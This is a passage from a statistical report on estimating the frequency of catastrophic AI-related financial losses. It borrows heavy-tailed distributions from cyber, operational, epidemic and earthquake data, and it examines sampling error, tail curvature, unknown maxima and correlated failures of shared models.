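| Moscadelli | Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | Infinite in six of the eight |
| Eling and Wirfs | 1,579 cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Infinite |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 cyber losses | Mostly below 0.5 | Infinite |
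| Eling and colleagues | 5,789 and 2,123 cyber losses | Mostly 1 or below | Mostly infinite |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | 31,911 complaints of €500 or more | Above 1 | Finite |

These differences greatly affect extrapolation. A thousandfold increase in severity divides the exceedance rate by about 32 if α is 0.5, but by about 2,000 if α is 1.1.

### Why the estimates disagree

The French data consist of victims' complaints, most of which came from individuals, even among the very large losses. Of the complaints for losses above €500, 87.5% were for fraud. A person can't usually lose much more than their savings and what they can borrow. The largest complaint was for about €8 million, whereas the Advisen data include several losses above $1 billion. If one fraudster cheats a thousand people, the Gendarmerie may receive a thousand small complaints, while a database organised by incident could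 record a single large loss. An α estimated from the French data therefore describes losses per victim reasonably well but is a poor guide to the total damage from one attack.

The French team also checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand. Most of the errors came from a missing decimal point, which could turn a €500.00 loss into a €50,000 one. Such errors put false values among the largest losses, which influence α the most. Any AI loss database compiled automatically from news reports would need the same check.

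The choice of threshold probably explains much of the very low α in the Advisen data. Malavasi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the GPD. In eight of the 14 categories this meant using no threshold, and in one of those eight the fit included a $50 loss. Some categories had only a few dozen losses, so the test had little power to reject the GPD there.

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives figures from the same database that show how α changes further up the tail. Of 4,667 losses, 5% exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The exceedance curve falls as if α were 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. Only about eight losses exceeded $1 billion, so the 0.92 estimate is rough, but it suggests that an α below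 0.5 describes the smaller losses better than the largest ones.

Shevchenko and colleagues also fitted a lognormal distribution to the losses, with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but even with unlimited data from this one, the Hill estimate of α would be 0.39 for the largest half of the losses, 0.66 for the largest tenth and 0.93 for the largest hundredth. An estimate below 1 is therefore not enough to show that the mean is infinite, especially if the threshold is low.

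Tail estimates also depend on how losses enter a database. In Eling and colleagues' Advisen data, malicious incidents cost more on average than negligent ones, but in SAS OpRisk the order was reversed. They suggest that Advisen contains more accidental data disclosures, which tend to cost little. Both databases rely on public information, so they may over-represent large losses and make the tail look too heavy. Eling and colleagues tested for this selection using the introduction of US breach notification laws and found no strong evidence that it was serious. That is reassuring about changes in disclosure rules, but selection could remain because only around 5% to 10% of Advisen incidents have a known financial loss, and companies may be more likely to disclose a cost when it is large.

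Policy limits can have the opposite effect. If an insurer pays at most $10 million per policy, a database of its payments will contain no loss above $10 million, however large the actual damage. Eling and colleagues mention a study by Woods and colleagues in which a gamma distribution, which has a light tail, fitted cyber losses better than heavy-tailed alternatives. That study inferred losses from insurance prices, so limits on cover may have hidden part of the tail. Limits do not explain the disagreement between the Advisen and French results, because neither database consists of insurance payments.

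### Changes over time

Estimates of α have changed over time, which makes a borrowed value harder to defend. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, with no significant change in the overall distribution of losses. But their estimates of α for malicious incidents fell, which means a heavier tail, while those for negligent incidents stayed the same or rose.

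Regressions by Malavasi and colleagues show the opposite trend for malicious data breaches, with α increasing between 2008 and 2020 even as the scale of losses grew. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they define malicious incidents differently and cover different years. Still, an analyst could find support for projecting α in either direction.

Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, also report that the median annual loss from a breach grew from $190,000 to nearly $3 million in 15 years. The median can rise this much without any change in α. If every loss became 15 times as large and α stayed at 0.74, losses above a fixed high severity would become about seven times as frequent. Anyone who borrows α still has to estimate the scale and the yearly rate from AI losses.

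### Extrapolating from insurance claims

A September 2026 study of cyber insurance claims uses a fitted tail to estimate losses far beyond its data. It starts with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion. These are too few for a good fit, so the analysts added more than 150 smaller events, which they call "cyber kittens", from claims made between 2020 and 2024. A language model helped them identify claims from different companies that shared a cause. The largest of these smaller events was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

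The claims did not include the total economic loss from each event, so the analysts used the number of victims instead, weighted by claim year. They fitted a power law using the threshold rule of Clauset and colleagues. The fitted density falls with size with an exponent of 1.74. The exceedance curve is the density added up over all larger sizes, so its exponent is lower by one, which gives α = 0.74.

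An event ten times as large should therefore be about 5.5 times as rare. The study's formula for this step misprints 10^−0.74 as 10^−1.74, which would give 0.018, but its stated answer of 0.183 matches the correct exponent.

The analysts then resampled their events with replacement 10,000 times, refitted the power law each time and calculated return periods. They valued a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion, rounding up from the $1.7 billion cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, the costliest event of those years.

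| Size relative to MOVEit | Assumed loss | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

For an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the standard deviation of the estimated return periods is three times their average. A few very long return periods must be raising the average, and most of the fits probably gave much shorter ones. Averaging return periods is also the less cautious choice for a study that sets out to find the worst case, because it makes the danger look smaller than averaging yearly rates does. If one fit gives 20 years and another gives 400, the average return period is 210 years, but the average rate corresponds to a return period of 38 years.

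The last row is also hard to reconcile with the others. In any one fit, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the return period by 10 to the power α. Fits with a high α weigh more heavily in the average as size increases, so the average should grow by at least as large a factor at each step as at the one before. Instead it grows 6.6-fold, then 7.4-fold, then only 4.4-fold. If the same 10,000 fits produced every row, the average for the largest event should be more than 1,600 years, not 906.

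The power law passed the usual plausibility test, with a p-value of 0.52. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cut-off both fitted slightly better on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. The analysts kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. This is reasonable as a pessimistic assumption, but a $200 billion loss every 206 years is not an upper bound, because a power law always allows larger losses.

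Using victims in place of dollars adds another assumption. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records an incident affects and the money it costs. In the claims data, CrowdStrike ranked third by weighted victims, although it was the costliest event. Suppose that the loss grows as the number of victims to the power β. Then

$$\alpha_{\text{money}}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{victims}}}{\beta}$$

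If loss is proportional to victims, β is 1 and α stays at 0.74. If doubling the victims raises the loss by 62%, β is 0.7 and α becomes 1.06, which gives a finite mean. A β below 1 is plausible because the study cites evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger.

The historical record gives mixed support for the fit, which predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine such events occurred in the 28 years from 1998. The probability of that would be about one in a million if the fit were right. The analysts respond that 82% of the losses came before 2005, and that only three of the nine events have happened since. Three is still more than the fit predicts, with a probability of about 4%. With CrowdStrike's cost as the base instead, only one event since 2005 is ten times as large, which agrees with the fit.

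Excluding the early years is defensible, since software and attacks have changed. But if the rate of very large events could fall so much within a decade, five years of recent claims are weak evidence about the next two centuries.

The study's conclusion that cyber risk is more insurable than people think also suits the insurance industry. Its analysts seem to work for an insurer, since the study encourages "other carriers and re-insurers" to repeat the analysis. They thank Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of catastrophes, for his guidance. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost*, Johansmeyer (2026) describes himself as a reinsurance broker who researches how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance. These ties don't make the estimates wrong, but they are a reason to want the same analysis from someone with no stake in the answer, although few people outside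 the industry have access to claims.

### The case for applying these tails to AI

When cyber risk was new, analysts borrowed tail estimates from operational losses, which were better recorded, but they disagreed about whether this worked. According to Dacorogna and colleagues, one team studied 30,000 cases compiled by the insurance broker Aon and judged cyber risk to be very similar to operational risk, while Eling and Wirfs concluded that the two differ.

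The argument for transfer is most convincing where AI changes how people commit a familiar crime. In the deepfake fraud against Arup, as in older frauds, an employee was tricked into transferring money to criminals. The $25 million loss is about three times the average of the 179 losses from phishing and similar deception in the data that Malavasi and colleagues used, so it would not look out of place there. Many future losses of this kind will probably enter cyber databases, whether or not anyone identifies AI's role.

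AI services, like other software, can also produce very large losses because many companies depend on one supplier. The loss from a supplier's failure is roughly the number of customers affected multiplied by the average loss per customer. If these two quantities are independent, the one with the heavier tail generally determines α for the total loss. If the number of affected customers has an α of 0.74 and losses per customer have a much lighter tail, the total also has an α of about 0.74. Losses from an AI supplier whose customers resemble those of MOVEit or CrowdStrike could then have a similar tail, even if its product fails for quite different reasons.

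But AI suppliers may have very different customers. Malavasi and colleagues found that α varies with a company's revenue, number of employees and industry, so the same failure could produce a different tail in a different group of users. A few AI developers also serve a large share of the market, so the number of people affected by a failure might be either small or close to the developer's whole user base, with little in between. A power law would fit that distribution poorly.

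People may also respond to AI failures more slowly. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it reached them, which limited the damage. A model that gives plausible but wrong medical or financial advice may do harm for months before anyone notices.

The case for transfer is weak for physical harm. The cyber databases measure money or records, not deaths, and a car crash involving a driver-assistance system has little in common with a data breach. A single α for all AI losses would be hard to justify when researchers cannot settle whether different kinds of cyber loss share one. Malavasi and colleagues tested whether they could distinguish a joint model for all cyber losses from separate models for each type. They could when they replaced each loss with its rank, but not when they used losses in dollars, because a few extreme values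 dominated that comparison.

We will not be able to tell soon from AI losses whether a tail estimate borrowed from cyber losses fits AI. If the cyber value of α is 0.74 and the true value for AI is 1.1, the corresponding values of ξ are 1.35 and 0.91. By the standard-error formula for maximum likelihood, it would take about 75 AI losses above the threshold for this difference in ξ to reach twice the standard error. At four such losses a year, that is almost 19 years.

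The cyber and operational estimates are therefore better used as a wide prior than as a fixed value. A normal prior for ξ with a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.35 gives α a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.5, which covers most of the published estimates. Combining this prior with the invented record of 20 AI losses gives a ξ of about 1.22, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.76. The return period of a $1 billion loss is then about 90 years, with a range of roughly 20 to 2,700 years across the interval. Without the prior, the 95% profile interval for ξ gave return periods from nine to more than 400,000 years. Nearly all of this narrowing comes from assuming that AI losses resemble cyber and operational ones.

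### Borrowing a whole distribution

A "lookalike distribution" takes more than α from the other hazard. The analyst chooses a hazard whose losses seem to arise in a similar way and rescales its loss distribution to the size of AI losses. To allow for extreme AI losses that the other hazard lacks, the analyst then adds a GPD component. If B(x) is the chance that a loss from the borrowed distribution exceeds x, G(x) is the same chance for the added component, and w is the fraction of losses that come from that component, the chance that an AI loss exceeds x is

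$$P(X>x)=(1-w)\,B(x)+w\,G(x)$$

This has a practical advantage over fitting the tail alone, because the borrowed part can describe ordinary losses even when there are few AI records. The analyst also has to state how AI might differ. Choosing w and the shape of the added component is difficult.

Suppose losses above $1 million occur four times a year. The borrowed distribution is a power law with α = 1.2, and 5% of losses come from an added component with α = 0.5. In five years we would expect 1.5 losses above $10 million, compared with 1.3 from the borrowed distribution alone. No one could detect that difference in a real record. But at $1 billion, the added component accounts for 87% of the exceedance rate and cuts the return period from about 1,000 years to 137.

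With w at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 losses in a five-year record comes from the added component. In that case, the data contain no direct information about that component's α, and the analyst must choose both w and the shape of G from scenarios or expert judgement.

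## How error grows beyond the largest observed loss

Even if every AI loss above $1 million comes from a single process that never changes, the estimated rate of billion-dollar losses can be badly wrong. The estimate of α depends on which 20 losses happened to occur. The tail may also bend, making its slope near $1 million a poor guide to its slope near $1 billion. There may be a maximum possible loss that a short record cannot reveal. Mistakes in choosing the threshold or fitting the curve add further error.

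### Sampling error

For a pure power law, the estimated yearly rate of losses above x is

$$\hat\Lambda(x)=\hat\lambda\left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

The logarithm of this rate is ln λ̂ − α̂ ln(x/u), so any error in α̂ is multiplied by ln(x/u), the logarithmic distance from the threshold. Since the standard error of α̂ is about α/√k,

$$\mathrm{SE}\left(\ln\hat\Lambda(x)\right)\approx\frac{\alpha\ln(x/u)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

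This leaves out the random error in the number of exceedances, which matters near the threshold but adds little far above it. With 20 losses, α = 1 and x/u = 1,000, the standard error is 1.54. The 95% range is then a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.54), or about 21, in either direction. The return period of a $1 billion loss, estimated at 250 years, could be anywhere from 12 to 5,200 years. (The earlier range of nine to more than 400,000 years was wider because a GPD has a second parameter to estimate.)

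| Severity | Multiple of the threshold | 95% factor either way, 20 losses | 95% factor either way, 400 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| $100 million | 100 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 21 | 2.0 |
| $1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 430 | 3.9 |

The factor grows steadily and does not jump at the largest observed loss. It is already about 6 at $58 million, the largest loss in the invented list.

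An analyst can also fix the return period and estimate the severity. The usual method for heavy tails is an estimator that Ishay Weissman published in 1978. In the notation used here, the loss with a return period of T years is

$$\hat x_T=u\,(\lambda T)^{\hat\xi}$$

*Dealing with seasonal variability and inter-site dependence in regional flood frequency analysis* (2017) explains Weissman's approximation as a moderately high value from the data multiplied by an extrapolation term. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes newer machine learning methods that let ξ depend on many predictors but still extrapolate with Weissman's approximation.

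*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (Bobbia, Dombry and Varron, 2019) gives the standard error of ln x̂_T as about ξ ln(λT)/√k, which is again 1.54 for the 250-year loss. The estimate of $1 billion therefore has a 95% range of about $48 million to $21 billion. The lower end is below the largest loss in the list.

They also show that the estimator converges on the right answer only if ln(λT)/√k shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and they call this a limit for extrapolation. The limit is loose because the logarithm grows slowly. If α is 1, estimating the rate of a $1 billion loss to within a factor of two takes about 380 exceedances, and a $1 trillion loss takes about 1,500. At four exceedances a year, collecting that many AI losses would take 95 or 380 years. Cyber databases already contain thousands of losses, and if sampling error were the only problem, they could support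 estimates for losses a million times the threshold.

Hydrologists often use simpler limits. One rule of thumb is to avoid return periods longer than about twice the length of the record. A stricter rule has been used in UK guidance for pooling data from similar rivers: the combined record should be five times as long as the return period. A 250-year estimate would need 125 years of data under the first rule and 1,250 under the second.

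These rules discourage reckless extrapolation, but they are based on years of data, while the sampling error depends on the number of exceedances and on ξ. The first rule allows a 10-year estimate from five years of AI losses. With 20 exceedances and ξ = 1, that estimate is $40 million, with a 95% range of $8 million to $200 million. For rainfall, where ξ is much smaller, the same rule permits a far smaller step beyond the data. *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation*, which concerns structures that must withstand floods, storms and droughts, derives its rules from how quickly the data's distribution approaches its limiting form. This is a better basis, but applying it requires knowledge of the distribution.

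### When the tail bends

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution, can look like a power law over a limited range, but its exceedance curve keeps getting steeper on logarithmic axes. The table uses a lognormal whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, scaled so that 10% of losses exceed $1 million. The local α is the steepness of the curve at each severity. The last column shows how much an analyst would overstate the probability by extending the slope at $1 million in a straight line.

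| Share of losses that are larger | Severity | Local α | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 0.88 | none |
| 1% | $8.1 million | 1.33 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1% | $37 million | 1.68 | 4 times |
| 0.01% | $131 million | 1.98 | 14 times |
| 1 in a million | $1.04 billion | 2.47 | 230 times |

If four losses a year exceed $1 million, the true return period of a $1.04 billion loss is 25,000 years, but the straight line gives 110 years. A record of 20 losses would hardly show the difference, because the lognormal predicts one loss above about $13 million and the straight line predicts two.

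In practice, an analyst would estimate α from all the losses above $1 million, not from the slope at that point. For this lognormal, the Hill method gives an average α of about 1.06, which still overstates the probability at $1.04 billion by a factor of about 65. With 20 losses, the 95% sampling range around that probability estimate is a factor of 25 either way, so it typically excludes the true probability. With 2,000 losses above the same threshold, the range shrinks to a factor of 1.4, but the overstatement remains the same. Extra data reduce the overstatement only if the analyst uses them to raise the threshold.

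A tail that bends on a log-log plot can also make an estimate too low. A GPD with ξ = 1 and σ = $0.5 million has a local α of 2 at a $1 million threshold, but α falls towards 1 at higher severities. Extending the slope at the threshold would understate the chance of passing $1 billion by a factor of 500.

Statisticians describe how quickly a tail straightens with a second-order condition. Let U(t) be the loss that one in t losses exceeds. The definition of a heavy tail is a first-order condition, that U(tx)/U(t) approaches x^ξ as t grows. If ξ is 1, for example, events that are ten times as rare are eventually ten times as large. The second-order condition describes the remaining error:

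$$\frac{U(tx)}{U(t)}\approx x^{\xi}\left[1+A(t)\,\frac{x^{\rho}-1}{\rho}\right]$$

A(t) measures how far the tail departs from a power law at the starting point, and ρ, which is zero or negative, determines how fast the departure fades further out. If A(t) is 0.1 and the analyst extrapolates to events 1,000 times as rare, the true loss is about 10% larger than the power law predicts when ρ is −1, and about 50% larger when ρ is −0.1. The same small departure can therefore lead to a harmless or a serious error depending on ρ, and 20 losses are too few to estimate ρ usefully.

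The condition also gives the bias that a low threshold causes in the Hill estimate of ξ. By Bobbia and colleagues' formula, this bias is about A/(1 − ρ), where A is the departure at the threshold.

The lognormal is a harder case because its α rises without limit, so there is no positive ξ to find. Its largest values belong to the same limiting class as those of the normal and exponential distributions. *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* studies return periods of a century or more for this class and finds that extrapolation can be "greatly limited", depending on the distribution. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* explains the error as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion, which is the gap between a curve and its tangent. For Weissman's estimator, this error behaves in much the same way across all heavy tails, but an analyst can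 rely on that result only if they know the tail is heavy.

Epidemic records show how hard it can be to establish the shape of a distribution's tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) analyzed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and concluded that the death tolls follow a power law with an apparently infinite mean. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) found that a lognormal distribution fits the same data well. Corral also simulated 72 lognormal death tolls, which reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law.

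A test comparing a lognormal with a power law favoured the lognormal unless the data were restricted to the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. The fitted power-law exponent α also kept rising with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. Neither result rules out a power law among the largest epidemics, and Corral accepts that one fits those 21 well.

The two fitted curves, a power law and a lognormal, barely differ within the range of the data. Among epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, the power law implies that 9% kill more than 33 million, and the lognormal implies 6%. For more than 3.3 billion deaths, the shares are 1.9% and 0.14%, a 14-fold difference that data on past epidemics can't resolve.

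### A maximum that the record cannot reveal

Because money and lives are finite, every real harm has a maximum. The simplest way to include a maximum H is to cut off the power law there and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With α = 1, a $1 million threshold and a $10 billion maximum, the cutoff raises the likelihood of any 20 losses below the maximum by only 0.2%, but it lowers the mean from infinity to $9.2 million per loss above the threshold.

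| Maximum loss | Increase in likelihood, α = 1 | Mean per exceedance, α = 1 | Mean per exceedance, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 22% | $4.7 million | $7.2 million |
| $1 billion | 2% | $6.9 million | $16 million |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | $9.2 million | $35 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.002% | $13.8 million | $145 million |
| None | – | infinite | infinite |

These differences in likelihood are far too small to justify choosing one row over another. A 95% profile interval excludes a value only if its likelihood is below about a seventh of the highest. Even a maximum of exactly $58 million, the largest loss in the list, has a likelihood only 42% higher than no maximum. The mean therefore depends largely on an assumption about losses larger than any in the list. With the $10 billion maximum and α = 1, over half of the $9.2 million mean comes from losses above $58 million.

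The rate of a particular loss is less sensitive to the maximum unless the loss is close to it. A $10 billion maximum lengthens the return period of a $1 billion loss from 250 to 278 years, and a $2 billion maximum lengthens it to 500.

Ahmad and Dobson faced the same problem with power failures. The largest event in their record had 1,540 line outages, and they roughly estimated the largest possible at 5,000. Imposing that limit changed the probabilities by only 0.03%, but it made the variance finite instead of infinite. Despite the uncertainty, they still think extrapolating beyond the largest observed blackout is better than ignoring the risk.

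Seismologists have closely studied whether a longer record could reveal the maximum, because they need to know the largest earthquake a region can produce. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so the energy they release follows a power law. A maximum magnitude therefore corresponds to a maximum loss in a power-law model.

If losses follow a power law up to H, the chance that the largest of k losses is no more than m is

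$$P(\text{largest}\le m)=\left[\frac{1-(u/m)^{\alpha}}{1-(u/H)^{\alpha}}\right]^{k}$$

The 95% upper limit for H is the value at which the probability of a largest loss of m or less is 5%. This probability falls as H rises, but for the invented list, where m is $58 million, it is still 71% when H is infinite, so there is no finite upper limit. There would be one only if the largest of the 20 losses were below about $7.2 million.

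Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, derived the earthquake version of this limit and showed that no other test under the same assumptions does better. They applied it to Japan, where the record contains 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between the years 684 and 2012. That record gives no finite upper limit on the maximum magnitude at confidence levels above about 93%. In eight zones in and around north-western Switzerland, distinguishing the lowest plausible maximum from the highest, or from no maximum, would take about 330 to 3,700 years of data with a 5% probability of each kind of error.

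Bayesian analysis has the same difficulty. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, found that without an assumed upper bound, the posterior probabilities for the maximum cannot be made to add up to 1. Adding a bound fixes this, but the result then depends so much on the chosen bound that they call the intervals "essentially meaningless".

Replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual decline doesn't help either, because only the few largest earthquakes carry information about where the decline begins. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) estimated the magnitude at which the power law stops holding worldwide. With 35.5 years of data, any value from 9.1 to infinity was possible. Data to the end of 2017, with no earthquake above 9.1, narrowed this to between 9.1 and 10.8. One earthquake of magnitude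 9.5 by 2047 would remove the upper limit again.

Some records do give finite estimates of the maximum. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) used 250 earthquakes from the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands and estimated a maximum magnitude of about 3.8. The 90% upper limits ranged from 3.98 to 4.50 depending on the method, a roughly sixfold difference in energy. A short record can therefore sometimes support an upper limit, but that limit depends on the model and on accepting a 10% chance of error.

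A safer approach is to estimate the largest event over a fixed future period. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) recommends this on the grounds that the all-time maximum is unstable. In the invented example, there is a 5% chance that the largest loss of the next ten years will exceed about $780 million. With a $10 billion maximum, that threshold falls to $720 million, so not knowing the maximum hardly affects the estimate, although errors in α still do.

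Holschneider and colleagues think independent physical evidence, such as long-term geological data, is more promising for finding the maximum itself. They warn that measurements from the same period as the earthquake record may only repeat its information. For AI losses, the number of people who use a system or the value of the assets it controls would be independent evidence, but a multiple of the largest loss so far would not.

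### Finite harms that appear to have an infinite mean

If outside evidence does supply a maximum, an analyst can use it to calculate a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose stretching the data so that the maximum moves to infinity, fitting a GPD to the stretched values, and then reversing the transformation. If L is the lowest harm considered and H the maximum, a harm Y becomes

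$$Z=L-H\ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

Small harms hardly change. With H set to a world population of 7.7 billion, 150 million deaths become about 151 million. Half the population, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion, and 7.6 billion becomes 33 billion. Z has no upper limit, so a GPD with ξ above 1 no longer contradicts the facts. Reversing the transformation gives a finite "shadow mean" for harms above L, so called because the data do not show it directly:

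$$E[Y]=L+(H-L)\,c^{\alpha}\,e^{c}\,\Gamma(1-\alpha,\,c),\qquad c=\frac{\sigma}{\xi H}$$

Here α is 1/ξ, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can calculate.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence since AD 1, with casualties scaled to today's world population. In their later study, they applied it to the 72 epidemics without this scaling. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for the published ξ and σ.

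| | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 145,000 casualties | 200,000 deaths |
| ξ (standard error) | 1.59 (0.13) | 1.62 (0.52) |
| Assumed maximum | 7.2 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Average of the recorded events above the threshold | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Published shadow mean | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |
| Shadow mean from the published ξ and σ | 30.5 million | 57 million |

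The method supports Cirillo and Taleb's main warning that the average of past events probably understates the danger. But their published mean for epidemics appears to be wrong. The formula gives this figure only with a smaller σ that describes all 72 epidemics, although they compare it with the average of the 25 above the threshold. With the σ fitted to those 25, the mean is nearly three times as large, so the published figure understates the risk.

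Both figures depend mainly on events larger than any on record. Nearly nine-tenths of the 57 million comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, the largest in the data. The 95% interval for ξ is also wide, from about 0.6 to 2.6. The mean would be finite without any maximum if ξ were below 1, and the epidemic data can't rule that out. The war data give stronger evidence against a finite mean. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the wars 100,000 times, fewer than 0.5% of the samples gave a ξ of 1 or less.

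Corral's lognormal is so wide that it also needs a maximum, even though its mean is finite without any transformation. His fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist.

The choice of H, the largest possible loss, affects estimates of deaths less than estimates of financial losses. Raising H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people increases the published mean for wars by only about 9%. But analysts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the largest possible financial loss from AI, and with the ξ fitted to wars, raising H tenfold multiplies the mean by about 2.4.

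The estimated mean also depends on how the maximum enters the model, as Chen and Wang warned. For the invented losses with α = 0.7 and a $10 billion maximum, cutting off the tail and rescaling it gives a mean of $35 million. Taleb and Cirillo's transformation gives $45 million, and counting every larger loss as exactly $10 billion gives $50 million. With the same α and threshold, a cut-off produces a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, although they claim it produces a higher one. They prefer a smooth transformation because it avoids an abrupt drop in probability at H, but there are no data near H to show whether real harms tail off smoothly.

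A maximum is most useful when a contract fixes it close to the observed losses. If an insurer pays at most $10 million per loss, its average payment on losses above $1 million is $4.3 million when α is 0.7, $3.3 million when α is 1 and $2.4 million when α is 1.5, so even a large error in α has a modest effect on the average. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer may hold many such contracts on the same source of risk. If one faulty AI model caused losses at 1,000 policyholders, the combined maximum would be $10 billion.

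## When the largest harms come from a different process

A fault in one AI model that costs 1,000 companies money on the same day is a different kind of event from 1,000 separate failures. Yet anyone who extrapolates from ordinary losses to catastrophes assumes that one process produces both. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, describes this view using the example of a great earthquake, which starts as a small one and keeps growing. If AI losses work the same way, large ones differ from small ones only in size, so we can learn about the large ones from the small ones.

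If a second process causes most of the largest losses, a GPD can fit the record perfectly and still give wrong estimates for catastrophes. The theorem behind the method does little to prevent this error, because the combined losses from two processes may approach a GPD only at severities beyond any in the record.

### A process that five years of data would probably miss

Suppose everyday AI losses above $1 million occur four times a year and follow a power law with α = 1.5. A separate process, such as the failure of a model that most companies use, causes one $10 billion loss every 50 years on average. The yearly rate of losses of at least $1 billion is then

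$$4\times 1{,}000^{-1.5}+\frac{1}{50}\approx 0.00013+0.02$$

The everyday losses contribute less than 1% of this rate.

| Loss of at least | Return period, everyday losses only | Return period, both processes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 months | 3 months |
| $10 million | 7.9 years | 6.8 years |
| $100 million | 250 years | 42 years |
| $1 billion | 7,900 years | 50 years |
| $10 billion | 250,000 years | 50 years |

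A five-year record has a 90% chance (e^−0.1) of containing no event from the second process. An analyst with that record could estimate α perfectly, find nothing wrong with the fit, and conclude that a $1 billion loss has a return period of 7,900 years. More data on everyday losses would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The missing process costs an average of $200 million a year, compared with $12 million for everyday losses.

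The other 10% of records include the $10 billion loss, but a single power law describes neither process. With 20 typical everyday losses and one of $10 billion, the Hill estimate of α is about 0.93. The fitted return periods are too long for a $1 billion loss (about 150 years) and a $10 billion loss (about 1,300 years), since the true figure for both is 50 years. For a $100 billion loss, the fitted return period is too short, at about 11,000 years instead of 7.9 million.

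### What an empty record rules out

If catastrophes occur independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit for r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r_{\max}=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

Medical researchers use a version called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/n.

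After five years without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. That is 30 times the true rate in the example. It would take 150 years without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to the true rate, and 3,000 years to show that the return period is at least 1,000 years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking researchers who report no side effects how thoroughly they looked. Nobody would overlook a $10 billion loss, but investigators might not trace it to an AI system.

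If companies fail independently, the limit can be lowered by counting companies as well as years. For example, 1,000 companies using AI for five years without a catastrophe make 5,000 company-years, which gives an upper limit of 0.06% per company per year. But if the companies all rely on the same model, they are closer to a single trial, and the limit for a failure of that model is still 0.6 a year.

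### One process or two?

For AI-enabled crime, a single process could plausibly produce both small and large harms. A criminal can send the same AI-written phishing emails to one company or to 10,000, so a small theft and a huge one may differ mainly in how far the attack spreads. Sornette reproduces a fit to identity-theft incidents in which α for the number of victims is about 0.7 and barely changes from year to year up to 2007. This stability is encouraging, but it is overstated because each year's curve includes all the earlier incidents.

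Power laws also describe many other hazards. Sornette's examples include earthquakes (α of about 0.67), wildfires (0.3 to 0.5) and wars (0.4). This pattern makes a power law a reasonable first guess for AI harm, but it does not determine α, and the hazards were not chosen at random.

People also respond more forcefully to large events than to small ones, as companies did during the NotPetya attack. This would make the largest losses rarer than under a power law, so extrapolating from everyday losses would overstate the danger.

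Shared suppliers could have the opposite effect. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models on which AI products are built. Sornette's stock-market example shows how large an error can result from treating dependent events as independent. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in one day about once every four years. If daily falls were independent, three such days in a row would occur about once in 4 million years, yet several crashes of that size have happened in recent decades. An analyst who multiplied together the failure rates of individual companies would likewise underestimate the chance that a fault in a shared model makes them all fail at once.

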